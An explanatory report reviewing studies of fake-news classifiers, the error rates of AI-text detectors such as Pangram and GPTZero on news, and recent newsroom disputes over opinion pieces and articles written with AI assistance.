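A classifier trained to identify fake news can accidentally learn to detect whether AI wrote a story. Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained ten classifiers on true stories written by people and false stories written by both people and ChatGPT. The training data contained no true AI-written stories, so AI style was a reliable sign of falsehood in that data. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true celebrity stories, each classifier accepted only between 24% and 58% of the paraphrases as real. Adding true AI-written stories to the training data raised the share to between 89% and 95%.

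A follow-up paper, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), shows how strongly the verdicts depend on the mix of stories in the training data. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, RoBERTa-large, on each kind of story. All the true stories in its training data were written by humans, while the share of false stories written by AI varied.

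| AI share of false training stories | Human, true | AI, true | Human, false | AI, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| One third | 77% | 22% | 80% | 99.6% |
| All | 98% | 20% | 12% | 99.8% |

When all the false stories in its training data were written by AI, the classifier caught almost all the AI-written fakes but only 12% of the human-written ones. When it was trained on true stories written by AI and false stories written by people, it caught only 4% of AI-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat AI style as a sign of truth.

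The classifier trained only on human-written news did surprisingly well on AI text, which suggests that false stories share some features whether a person or an AI writes them. But those features may be specific to celebrity gossip. On a small collection of political news, the same classifier labeled only 31% of true human-written articles as true, down from 84%.

There is some evidence that false AI text has a detectable style. In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) told an older language model, Llama 2, to rewrite AI-written articles as fake news, and measured the probability it gave each word of the existing text. Words in false articles tended to get higher probabilities than words in true ones. A classifier using these probabilities from each article's most informative sentences was 93.7% accurate on AI-written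 celebrity news.

This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, but ChatGPT had paraphrased complete stories to produce the true articles and made up the false ones from a headline and a short description. The classifier may have learned to tell paraphrasing from invention. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier also reached 89.7% on the same articles, so they may be easy to classify. A stronger test would have a model write true and false articles from equally detailed notes.

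### Asking current models to judge truth

Another approach is to ask a language model directly whether a story is true. *Many Ways to Be Fake* tests this with 6,798 fake articles. The strategies for writing them came from an earlier study of how people use AI to produce fake news. The researchers started with claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false, and used language models, mainly GPT-5 mini, to turn them into news stories in six ways:

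- **Direct prompting:** the model invents an event on a given topic.
- **False statement expansion:** the model writes a full report as if a false claim were true.
- **Style imitation:** the model invents a story in the style of a real article.
- **Minor misrepresentation:** the model makes small changes to the facts.
- **Fact mismatch:** the model combines a true claim with background from a different story.
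- **Contextual fabrication:** the model surrounds a claim with invented people, places or events.

A language model then revised each story by adding invented authorities, extra background or true facts, or making the style more like a newspaper's. The researchers tested nine models as fact-checkers, which had to label each article real or fake from its headline and text alone. The table shows the share of fake articles that each of three models caught. The ranges cover two ways of revising the stories, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium amount of reasoning.

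| Strategy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement expansion | 29% | 88–89% | 95% |
| Direct prompting | 10–12% | 64–67% | 90–92% |
| Style imitation | 12–13% | 60–64% | 75–77% |
| Contextual fabrication | 1–2% | 46–56% | 70–78% |
| Fact mismatch | 2% | 43–47% | 63–66% |
| Minor misrepresentation | 1–2% | 46–52% | 61–66% |

Newer models did much better, but even Gemini 3 Flash missed about a third of the stories that mixed true and false content most subtly, which are also the stories a careful propagandist would prefer. Invented authorities made a story easier to catch, probably because they added another false claim for the model to detect. Adding true facts or polishing the style made detection harder.

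More reasoning improved Gemini 3 Flash's results for every strategy, but GPT-5.1 did worse on three of the six. With direct prompting, for example, GPT-5.1's results fell from 71–73% with no reasoning to 64–67%.

The results also varied by subject. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both did best on AI and technology and struggled with public health. Gemini 3 Flash was comparatively weak on politics, and GPT-5.1 on local and community news. Wang, Koneru and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained less about local events. Weakness on local news is a serious limitation for checking newspapers, because Russell and colleagues found a higher share of AI text in small newspapers than in large ones. A model may have no record of a town council vote, and a false report of one can be entirely plausible.

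Every article in the test was fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have scored 100%. The researchers also defined "fake" by how they produced an article, without checking each claim, and some articles may contain only slight distortions. Two reviewers checked a sample of 480 articles, and after cleaning, 96% met the researchers' standard.

Lai tested how often models call true stories fake by giving four models real articles from the same celebrity news collection, again without access to outside sources. GPT-5.2 labelled 12.1% of the hard news (such as politics and crime) and 20.9% of the entertainment news as fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 7.4% and 17.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few of these errors, so Gemini's high scores in *Many Ways to Be Fake* are unlikely to come from calling everything fake. But the collection dates from 2020 or earlier, so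 the models may have seen some of the stories in training.

The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran DeepSeek on 249 true entertainment stories that it had labeled fake, the verdict changed for 94 of them, even though Lai had turned off the randomness in its word choice.

Lai's study also tests, on a small sample, whether current models are biased against AI style. DeepSeek rewrote 50 true entertainment stories as hard news, keeping their main facts. GPT-5.2 classified 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites as fake, while DeepSeek classified 5 of each as fake. The sample is too small to establish a bias, and the rewriting changed the type of story as well as its author. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found a clearer problem in three smaller models. Changing an article's style but not its facts made them much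 less accurate but left their confidence unchanged.

### The case for still checking origin

Some editors care about authorship for its own sake, but it can also help them find errors. In Russell and colleagues' fact check, 41% of the "AI-generated" articles contained an error, compared with 5% of the "human-written" ones. An editor with time to check only a few articles might therefore find far more errors by starting with those flagged as AI-generated.

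The main reason to use such a shortcut is that professional fact-checking is, as Su, Cardie and Nakov describe it, expensive and time-consuming. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on every article in their audit but checked the facts in only 200. Breaking news is even harder to fact-check because there may be nothing to check it against. For most of an hour in 2009, a fact-checker could not have used a network's report to confirm TMZ's story, but a detector could have immediately assessed whether AI wrote it.

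Software that judges whether news is true is faster than a human fact-checker, but it can make more false accusations than a good AI-text detector. At the rate Lai measured, GPT-5.2 would call about 121 of 1,000 true hard news stories fake. Pangram would wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 human-written articles as AI-generated, based on its error rate on old opinion pieces. The two tests used different articles and counted different accusations, one that a story is false and the other that AI wrote it.

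A newsroom could use an AI-text detector to decide which articles to check first, then verify their claims against outside sources. This would save time only if AI-written articles continued to contain more errors than human-written ones. An editor would also need to check some unflagged articles, since a propagandist can write a false story by hand or falsify a true one by changing one word.

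## How often detectors make mistakes on news

Whether news needs its own detector depends largely on whether detectors make more mistakes on news than on other writing, which can be tested. J-Guard was designed on the assumption that they do. Published false positive rates on news range from zero to almost 90%, mostly because the detectors differ, so an average would mean little. Comparing one detector's results across several kinds of writing is more useful.

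### One model, two training sets

Morloher and colleagues got both a very high and a very low false positive rate on the same news articles by changing only RoBERTa's training data. They took 1,199 human-written articles from a collection of HuffPost links dated 2012 to 2022. From each article's headline, they generated three AI versions, 3,597 in total, using the freely downloadable models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The prompt banned typical AI words such as "delve", and the researchers cut every text to about 150 words to make length less useful as a clue.

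The table shows the results at the default threshold of 0.5, along with a further test on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

| Classifier and training data | Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, question-and-answer text | News | 1 of 1,199 (0.08%) | 46% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa, question-and-answer text | News | 520 of 1,199 (43.37%) | 99.7% | 0.806 |
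| RoBERTa, varied collection | News | 1 of 1,199 (0.08%) | 48% | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa, varied collection | Wikipedia | 339 of 2,000 (16.95%) | 87% | 0.908 |

The 48% recall makes the third classifier look worse than it is. Its AUROC of 0.995 is nearly perfect, but about half the AI articles scored below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them with few extra false positives. No threshold would have worked well for RoBERTa trained on question-and-answer text, because its scores for human and AI articles overlapped too much.

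The AUROC of 0.995 may overstate how well the classifier detects AI-generated news, because the human and AI articles differed in more than their origin. Morloher and colleagues call their test "hyper-local news", but only the AI articles were written for a neighbourhood. The human ones came from HuffPost's links and were national in scope, a mismatch the researchers acknowledge. The words that contributed most to an "AI" verdict included "If", "interested" and "questions", which came from closing invitations to get in touch. "Charity" and "Sally" also ranked highly, because the models often invented heartwarming community stories. A report on national politics would contain few of these words, whether a person or a model wrote it.

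This mismatch cannot explain the 43.37% false positive rate, which depends only on the human articles. But the researchers trained each classifier only once, so they can't say how much the rate would vary between training runs.

### Formal writing and invented names

Morloher and colleagues call the 16.95% false positive rate on Wikipedia the "Wikipedia Paradox" and attribute it to the evenness of formal, factual prose, but they did not measure that evenness. Their evidence comes from a few wrongly flagged entries, for which they estimated how much each word contributed to the verdict. In one entry, the words that counted most towards "AI" included "John", "original" and "an", and each had only a tiny effect.

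The researchers also admit that the Wikipedia test changed two things at once, because its AI texts came from an older OpenAI model, GPT-3 Curie. The older model could affect recall but not the false positive rate, which was measured on 2,000 human-written texts with the threshold unchanged. The cause of the false positives must lie in the human writing or in how the classifier learned to judge it. The classifier may have flagged encyclopedia entries because they are formal, or because they differ from the human-written part of its training data, which consisted largely of Reddit posts, web text and answers to questions.

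The same classifier flagged only one news article, which suggests that formality alone doesn't explain its mistakes on Wikipedia. The news articles came from HuffPost, whose categories include comedy and home life as well as politics, so some were probably informal. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect the Wikipedia problem to recur in newspapers.

The researchers also examined AI articles that the classifiers had mistaken for human writing. One described a trial involving the group Cowboys for Trump, and DistilBERT gave it a 0.02% chance of being AI-written. The names of a courthouse, a judge and another person contributed strongly to the "human" classification, as did a dramatic opening about "a tense silence". Morloher and colleagues call this "specificity bias". Human reporters usually name people and places, so the classifiers treat names as evidence of human writing, even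 when a model has made them up.

This explanation is plausible but probably accounts for few of the AI articles that RoBERTa missed after training on the varied collection. Most of them still scored higher than the human articles, so the threshold was the main problem. The researchers also chose their examples from the failures and did not compare how often names appeared in the articles the classifiers caught. A better test would add or remove names in otherwise identical articles and measure the change in score.

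### News compared with other writing

The most useful comparison of detectors is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the University of Chicago study that Pangram cites for its 0.08% false positive rate on news. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and on passages of similar length and content written by four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows the false positive rates.

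| | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 77.75% |
| Blogs | 0% | 0% | 0.50% | 64.88% |
| Novels | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53.15% |
| Résumés | 0% | 0.13% | 0% | 69.14% |
| Product reviews | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% | 30.63% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% | 51.75% |

The three commercial detectors made mistakes on news about as often as on blogs and novels, and mostly less often than on reviews. The small differences mean little, since GPTZero's 1.00% error rate on news represents about three articles and Pangram's 0.08% is equivalent to one error in 1,200 judgments. The detectors may have done worse on reviews because the texts were short. The product reviews averaged 80 words, compared with 460 for the news articles.

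The old RoBERTa detector did worse on news than on any other category. Its AUROC on news was between 0.40 and 0.47, which is worse than random guessing (0.50). An outdated detector of the same kind also did poorly in the J-Guard tests until the researchers retrained it on news.

These rates are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each kind of writing, using the same texts they then tested. A newsroom could not do this because it would not already know which texts were AI-generated. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all kinds of writing, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and RoBERTa 95%.

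The Kazakh study *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* compares 15 detectors on four kinds of human writing from before ChatGPT: news, encyclopedia entries, web pages and student work. Only one detector had its highest false positive rate on news, while six had their lowest. The first Pangram classifier that Emi and Spero built also had its lowest false positive rate on news.

The error rate on news also depends strongly on the detector. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included two detectors with opposite patterns of false positives. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, wrongly flagged 47.7% of human-written news articles but only 16.3% of student essays. RADAR, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 0.1% of the news articles and 28.8% of the essays. However, RADAR also caught only 2% of the news articles in which a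 language model had edited every sentence, so its low error rate on human-written news came from labelling nearly all news "human".

The same method can have very different false positive rates on news. In *Echoes of Automation*, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 2.97% of about 17,000 old Washington Post articles, far below the 47.7% that Bsharat and colleagues found. The two studies may have used different thresholds or scoring models, and either could affect the results more than the kind of writing. On the same Post articles, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.12% (about 20 articles) and Binoculars 0.04% (about 7). The researchers picked these three detectors because they did best in this test, so other tools would probably have made more errors.

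Recent tests of strong detectors have found almost no false positives on any kind of writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human-written texts. Only 50 of those were news articles, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 9,687 English texts, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general language model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, flagged one. Bradley Emi of Pangram co-wrote the paper, but the test used public collections that others can check.

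Language models might recognize old articles as human-written more easily because dates in the text show that they predate ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues tested this by changing every year to "2026" in 190 texts, and the verdicts of three leading models barely changed. They also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. Of the 812 that Pangram had labelled human-written, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI-generated, and other models flagged up to 5%. Some of these flags may be correct, because it isn't known whether a person or an AI wrote each article.

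On this evidence, news is not unusually prone to false positives. The best detectors make about as few mistakes on news as on blogs, novels or essays, and fewer than on short reviews. Weaker detectors may do much better or much worse on news, depending on how their makers built them. These comparisons give no separate figures for routine items such as weather alerts and match results, which Pangram's own documentation treats as a risk.

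Error rates depend far more on the tool than on the kind of writing. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on articles published years before ChatGPT. Sidekicker.ai scored every article as at least 71% AI-written, while a couple of other detectors accurately recognised human writing.

### Missed articles in older tests

Two studies from 2024 concluded that detectors could not reliably find machine-written news. Both used models that are now old, and newer detectors have overcome some of the problems the studies found.

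In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) studied how easily someone could run a fake news site in a language that made up little of the underlying model's training data. They took Llama, a Meta model trained mostly on English, and trained it further on 40,000 Italian news articles. Repeating one training run and generating the articles would cost about $100 in rented computing.

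The researchers then recruited 93 native Italian speakers. Each question showed the opening of a real article, followed by either its real continuation or one written by the model. Five people rated each passage from "certainly human-written" to "certainly machine-generated", and the researchers averaged their ratings. With the larger model, the raters were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the extra training, when the model sometimes switched into English mid-story, they were right 74% of the time.

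Practice may help people more than this suggests. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that the majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. The participants worked in English and saw articles instead of short continuations, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Puccetti and colleagues also tested DetectGPT, a statistical detection program. It was about 80% accurate, but they set its threshold knowing that exactly half the passages were machine-written. The method also needed word probabilities from the model that produced the text, which the owner of a fake news site would not share.

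The researchers tried to get around this by training their own copy of the model. A small amount of news was enough when they started from the same base model as the fake site. On articles written by Mistral, a copy trained on about 4,000 articles reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the model that wrote them. Copies built from Llama 2 scored no more than 0.61 on the same articles, so an investigator would have to know, or guess, which model the site used.

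Trained classifiers worked without word probabilities but needed many labelled examples. One classifier was between 84% and 92% accurate when trained on 8,000 labelled texts, depending on which model had written the news, but was close to guessing in most of the tests when trained on 2,000. A site might do harm before investigators could collect enough of its articles to train a classifier.

Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there were no practical ways to detect AI-generated news sites. Their conclusion was fair for the methods they tried, but they didn't test a commercial detector already trained on text from many models. NewsGuard now uses one to find sites that may be AI-generated, without knowing which model each site uses.

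The other study, *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, looked at news on social media, where a propagandist might post only a few sentences. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) had six small language models continue CNN articles from their first ten words. The researchers cut both the human and machine versions to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of human posts.

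Zephyr, a chatbot, was the hardest model to detect. GPTZero caught 88% of its posts, Fast-DetectGPT 86% and OpenAI's old detector 57%. Two classifiers trained for the study on CNN-style posts caught 93% and 95%.

Simple changes to how Zephyr generated the posts made them much harder to detect. At worst, Fast-DetectGPT caught only 24% of the posts and GPTZero 54%. The classifier trained on posts from three different models did best, always catching at least 84%. But a platform could hardly use these detector settings, because a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 human posts.

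### Missed articles in newer tests

Later detectors rarely miss an article written entirely by a language model. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 tests, Pangram missed at most 0.33% of the news articles from any of the four models, and GPTZero missed between 0% and 1.67%. Both detectors generally missed fewer news articles than reviews.

Tests on models from 2026 show similar results, although few of them give separate figures for news. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts across 24 collections, which included news. A language model can also be cheaper than a commercial detector. The researchers paid about $27 per 1,000 texts for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with a standard price of $376 for Pangram. But cheaper models can be more likely to flag human writing as AI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for about 14% of a smaller sample of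 human-written text.

Detectors miss AI text more often when a model imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It also asked for pieces on the same topics with a simple prompt and no examples. The table shows the share of pieces that each detector (as available in June 2026) failed to label "AI".

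| | Simple prompt | Imitating an author |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% |

Pangram's miss rate varied widely with the kind of writing. It missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing, 4% of the blog posts and 1% of the fiction. Its overall miss rate was 10%, or 6% if "mixed" verdicts count as successes. Epoch AI did not test news, so it is unclear whether the miss rate for news would be closer to that for fiction or science. A test on news is the most important one missing, because a newsroom can easily give a model a reporter's past articles to imitate.

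Human editing, or an AI rewrite of a human draft, can also hide the use of AI. For example, Pangram missed rewritten scientific abstracts far more often than it misses fully AI-written texts. The evidence that detectors catch nearly all AI text therefore applies much less to newspapers where reporters use AI as an assistant than to newsbots that publish unedited AI text.

### Style, length and training data

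News style seems to cause few of the errors that good detectors make. Professional editing might make news look machine-written by smoothing away the irregularities of human prose. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested this on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, comparing each original with a professionally edited version. In manuscripts from before 2023, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, edited or not. Academic papers are not news, but if polish alone made prose look machine-written, editing should have raised the false positive rates of both Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE.

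Style matters more for weak detectors. The old RoBERTa classifier had an error rate of 77.75% on news and 53.15% on novels, and the way news is written may partly explain the difference. But a detector that wrongly flags about half of novels is too unreliable to fix by adjusting it for news and needs to be replaced.

Short texts cause errors of both kinds. In the Kazakh study, a classifier called mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of excerpts cut to 50 words. This was partly because 18.5% of the machine texts in its training data were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so it had apparently learned to treat short texts as machine-written. Raising its threshold cut the rate on excerpts to 1.0%. Shortening passages does not always increase false flags, however. The detector that flagged 81.4% of full passages flagged only 14.2% of the excerpts.

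The main risk with commercial detectors on very short news is that they miss AI text. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words, and their percentages imply that only nine were news. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human versions, but Pangram missed two of the nine written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed four. The sample is tiny, but it suggests caution about a "human" verdict on a news alert or social media post.

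Detectors make their largest errors on text unlike their training data, and many of these errors look as if they were caused by news writing itself. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues tested their two classifiers, which were trained on CNN articles, on 10,000 human-written BBC texts. The false positive rate rose from 4% to 32% for one and from 6% to 40% for the other. Both sets of articles were news, so the genre cannot explain the increase. The researchers suspect the difference between American and British English, though differences in house style or in how the collections were prepared may also have contributed. Fast-DetectGPT, which was not trained on CNN articles, stayed at 5%, and GPTZero at its normal settings flagged less than 0.3% of either set.

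The same weakness leads detectors to miss text from unfamiliar language models. The Kazakh mDeBERTa classifier caught nearly all the text from the four models whose output it was trained on. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan whose output was not in the training data.

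## What counts as an AI-generated article when people and machines share the work

A detector's error rate means little unless people agree on which texts are AI-generated. Agreement is easy when a reporter writes an article without help, or when a newsbot publishes a language model's output unedited. Many articles now fall in between, and newsrooms disagree about which of them break the rules.

### Three opinion pieces written with AI

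The table compares three opinion pieces from 2026. In each case the author, the author's employer or the newspaper confirmed that AI had played a part.

| | Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times | Stanley Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal | Cath Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Condensed a longer draft | Helped with the draft, to an unknown extent | Turned the author's own material into early drafts |
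| Pangram's result | 79% AI, a mix of human and AI | 100% AI | AI-generated |
| Newspaper's rule | No AI in the writing process | The argument must be the author's own | AI for research and ideas, but not for writing |
| Outcome | Note added | Editor defended the piece | Article removed |

Hausmann, a Harvard professor, argued in an August Financial Times column that President Trump's tariffs had failed to shrink the US current account deficit. Some readers complained in the comments that the column was obviously AI-written. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reports that, three days after publication, the newspaper added a note saying AI had condensed the draft before Hausmann submitted it.

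The ideas were probably Hausmann's own. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, points out that the column built on more than 20 years of Hausmann's research. The column could still score 79%, because a model that condenses a draft may reword most of its sentences without adding an idea. Drezner considers the breach of the newspaper's rules clearly unethical but is less sure how serious it was. He quotes Ren LaForme of Poynter, a journalism institute, who asks how condensing a column differs from using AI to cut 200 words from a draft. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, also doubts that a ban on condensing one's own work makes sense, since Microsoft Word has long flagged sentences for writers to reconsider.

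Druckenmiller's column, which criticised the US Treasury secretary's intervention in the bond market, appeared less than two weeks later. "Of course I used AI," he told the news site NOTUS (Stein, 2026, *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). But Tobitt reports that he denied AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. A score of 100% does not show how much he contributed, because the detector analyses only the final wording.

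Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, said a piece should be judged by whether it reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the newspaper said Druckenmiller had broken no rule, and that it did not tell readers about the AI even after he confirmed using it. The Journal's newsroom follows different standards from its opinion pages. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent, while Gigot dismissed critics as "media hall monitors".

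One defence of Druckenmiller is that prominent people have long put their names to columns that someone else wrote. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host whom Nover quotes, says this caused little controversy before AI. The comparison shows that newspapers have not always expected guest writers to write their own columns, but it does not settle whether AI use should be disclosed. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed it, because readers want to know whether a human wrote what they are reading.

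Ellis studies academic integrity at Western Sydney University. Her article urged students not to hand their thinking over to technology. The university said she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot, which summarised it and provided the basis for early drafts. Ellis said she had written the piece "with AI", which she considered very different from having AI write it. An editor at the Herald said neither she nor the university had told the newspaper about the use of AI, according to InternetUA's *Подвійні стандарти. У Сіднеї викладачка написала колонку про шкоду ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The university replied that tools such as Pangram can detect the use of AI but cannot judge whether it was justified.

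The column that scored 100% stayed online without a note, while Hausmann's, which scored 79%, received a public reprimand. Hausmann's column also shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. In the 2026 count of guest columns in three American newspapers, Pangram labelled a column "AI" when it attributed at least 80% of the text to AI, so Hausmann's would have counted as only partly AI-generated.

### What newsrooms allow

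Even a strict rule needs interpretation. The Financial Times's code forbids using generative AI to write "an article or article text for publication" unless an exception is approved. Someone could read this as a ban on having AI write a column but not on having it shorten one. In its note on Hausmann's piece, the newspaper described the rule more broadly, as a ban on AI "in the writing process".

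Crikey, an Australian news site, bans even minor uses of AI. In March 2026 it took down four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political adviser. She said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check spelling, suggest subheadings and, in some cases, find better phrasing. Crikey's editor admitted that the site had not sent her its guidelines beforehand. A detector would probably be a poor way to enforce this rule, since a corrected spelling leaves almost no trace of AI in the text.

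Other newsrooms distinguish between writing and research. Berlingske, a Danish newspaper, bans AI for "direct article production" but allows it for research and summaries where appropriate. In May 2026 it suspended a journalist over an article with invented quotes and experts. The false material came from a tool that was supposed to summarise quotes from an earlier article but never received that article. The problem started with summarising, which the rules sometimes allow, and became serious because nobody checked the result.

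In 2026, The New York Times stopped working with a freelance book reviewer after his AI tool inserted language from a Guardian review into his draft. The newspaper said his reliance on AI and his use of another writer's work both violated its standards. In a separate case that year, a Times reporter published an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation. In its correction, the newspaper faulted the reporter for not checking the tool's output. The summary was only a few sentences long, so the article as a whole could have received a low AI score despite the serious error.

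Some publications are open about using AI to write. Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios explains in *Writing with AI* (2026) how he instructs a language model to challenge his thinking and then write in his style. Waibel (2026) reports in *Eine Zeitung aus Italien veröffentlicht seit 2025 KI-generierte Texte* that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio has included AI-generated texts in its print edition since 2025. Correctly flagging an article in Crikey as AI-generated provides evidence of a broken rule, but correctly flagging one of Il Foglio's AI texts only confirms what the newspaper has disclosed.

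In *Stop asking writers if they used AI. Just ask them how much*, Brewster (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 5. The scale would distinguish Tarnawsky's spell-checking from a column that a model drafted. But the writer would have to supply the rating, because a detector's percentage estimates how much of the final wording came from AI, not how much of the work AI did.

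### An American newspaper that discloses AI drafting

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, publishes AI-drafted news on its website, Cleveland.com. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describes the process. A reporter gathers facts and quotes and sends the notes to an editor on the newspaper's "rewrite desk". The editor has an AI tool draft an article from the notes, reviews it and sends it back to the reporter for a final check. The newspaper names the Express Desk alongside the reporter on the published article and tells readers in a note at the bottom that AI tools assisted and staff reviewed the text.

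The newspaper uses the system mostly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties, where reporters are expected to file four stories a day. Some begin as press releases, while others require original reporting. Hannah Drown, one of the reporters, submitted notes about the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cars and got a draft that became a 600-word article. She says she still decides what the news is and sets the story's tone. The newspaper also has a tool that turns its reporters' podcasts into articles. AI writes the text of these articles, but the facts and perhaps many of the phrases come from people.

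A current or former journalist at the newspaper told The Washington Post that the AI articles had few safeguards. Chris Quinn, the newspaper's editor, replied that a reporter and an editor review every one.

In September 2026 one of the newspaper's reporters, Kaitlin Durbin, found her name on a story published during her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed any of it. The newspaper called the byline an error and changed it to the Express Desk, Tobitt reports. Someone else may still have reviewed the story.

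### Seven definitions of AI-generated text

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI-generated text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) identified five definitions in earlier work and added two of their own, content-based and author-based. The table shows what counts as AI-generated under each definition and a use they suggest for it.

| Definition | What counts as AI-generated | Suggested use |
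|---|---|---|
| Document-level | A whole text with enough AI-written words | Finding networks of propaganda bots |
| Boundary-level | Long AI passages that alternate with human ones | Finding fake news that remixes human-written stories |
| Sentence-level | Each sentence with enough AI-written words | Showing readers which parts of an article AI wrote |
| Intent-based | AI sentences that came from a forbidden request | Checking whether AI polished an essay or wrote it |
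| Content-based | AI sentences with forbidden content | Checking whether AI wrote a paper's survey of earlier research |
| Membership-based | Phrases missing from a collection of human writing | Comparing a contract with existing legal documents |
| Author-based | Phrases missing from the author's earlier writing | Comparing an essay with a student's past work |

The first five depend on how someone produced the text. Dycke and colleagues call this history its "genesis": a record of whether each token came from a person, a language model or both, and of the prompt behind any AI text. For the document-level and sentence-level definitions, they calculate

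AI share = number of AI tokens / total number of tokens,

and count the text or sentence as AI-generated if this share is at least τ, a minimum that someone has to choose.

Suppose a column has ten sentences of 20 tokens each. The columnist writes eight and a language model adds two. At the columnist's request, the model then polishes three of the columnist's sentences, replacing 12 tokens in each. The model has now produced 40 + 36 = 76 of the 200 tokens, so the AI share is 38%. The column is AI-generated if the threshold τ is 10% but human-written if τ is 50%. At the sentence level, with τ at 50%, the two new sentences and the three polished ones are AI-generated. An intent-based rule that permits polishing would count only the two new ones.

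Different newsroom rules match different definitions. Crikey's ban is close to a document-level definition with τ near zero. Gigot's test is closer to a content-based definition, because it depends on whose argument the column makes. The two membership-style definitions don't depend on who wrote the text, so a stock phrase could count as human even if a model produced it.

### How the definition changes a detector's results

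To test detectors under these definitions, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change. They asked each person to write one text alone and three with a language model, which could continue the text or revise a selected passage. The researchers discarded texts into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters at once from elsewhere. This left 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI.

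In one study of people writing with an AI model, AI produced an average of 51% of a text's tokens, and the text switched between human and AI writing about 23 times. Texts in one older test collection, built by artificially combining human and AI passages, averaged fewer than three switches. Journalists may mix human and AI writing differently from the study's participants, who wrote essays and scientific texts rather than news, had about ten minutes for each text, and had to use the model in three of the four.

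The table shows results for two commercial detectors, with τ set to 50% where it applies. The last two columns give the share of text that each detector flagged even though the definition counted it as human.

| Definition | GPTZero F1 | Pangram F1 | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level | 0.91 | 0.93 | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentence-level | 0.87 | 0.85 | 18.1% | 33.5% |
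| Membership-based | 0.73 | 0.74 | 37.1% | 41.9% |
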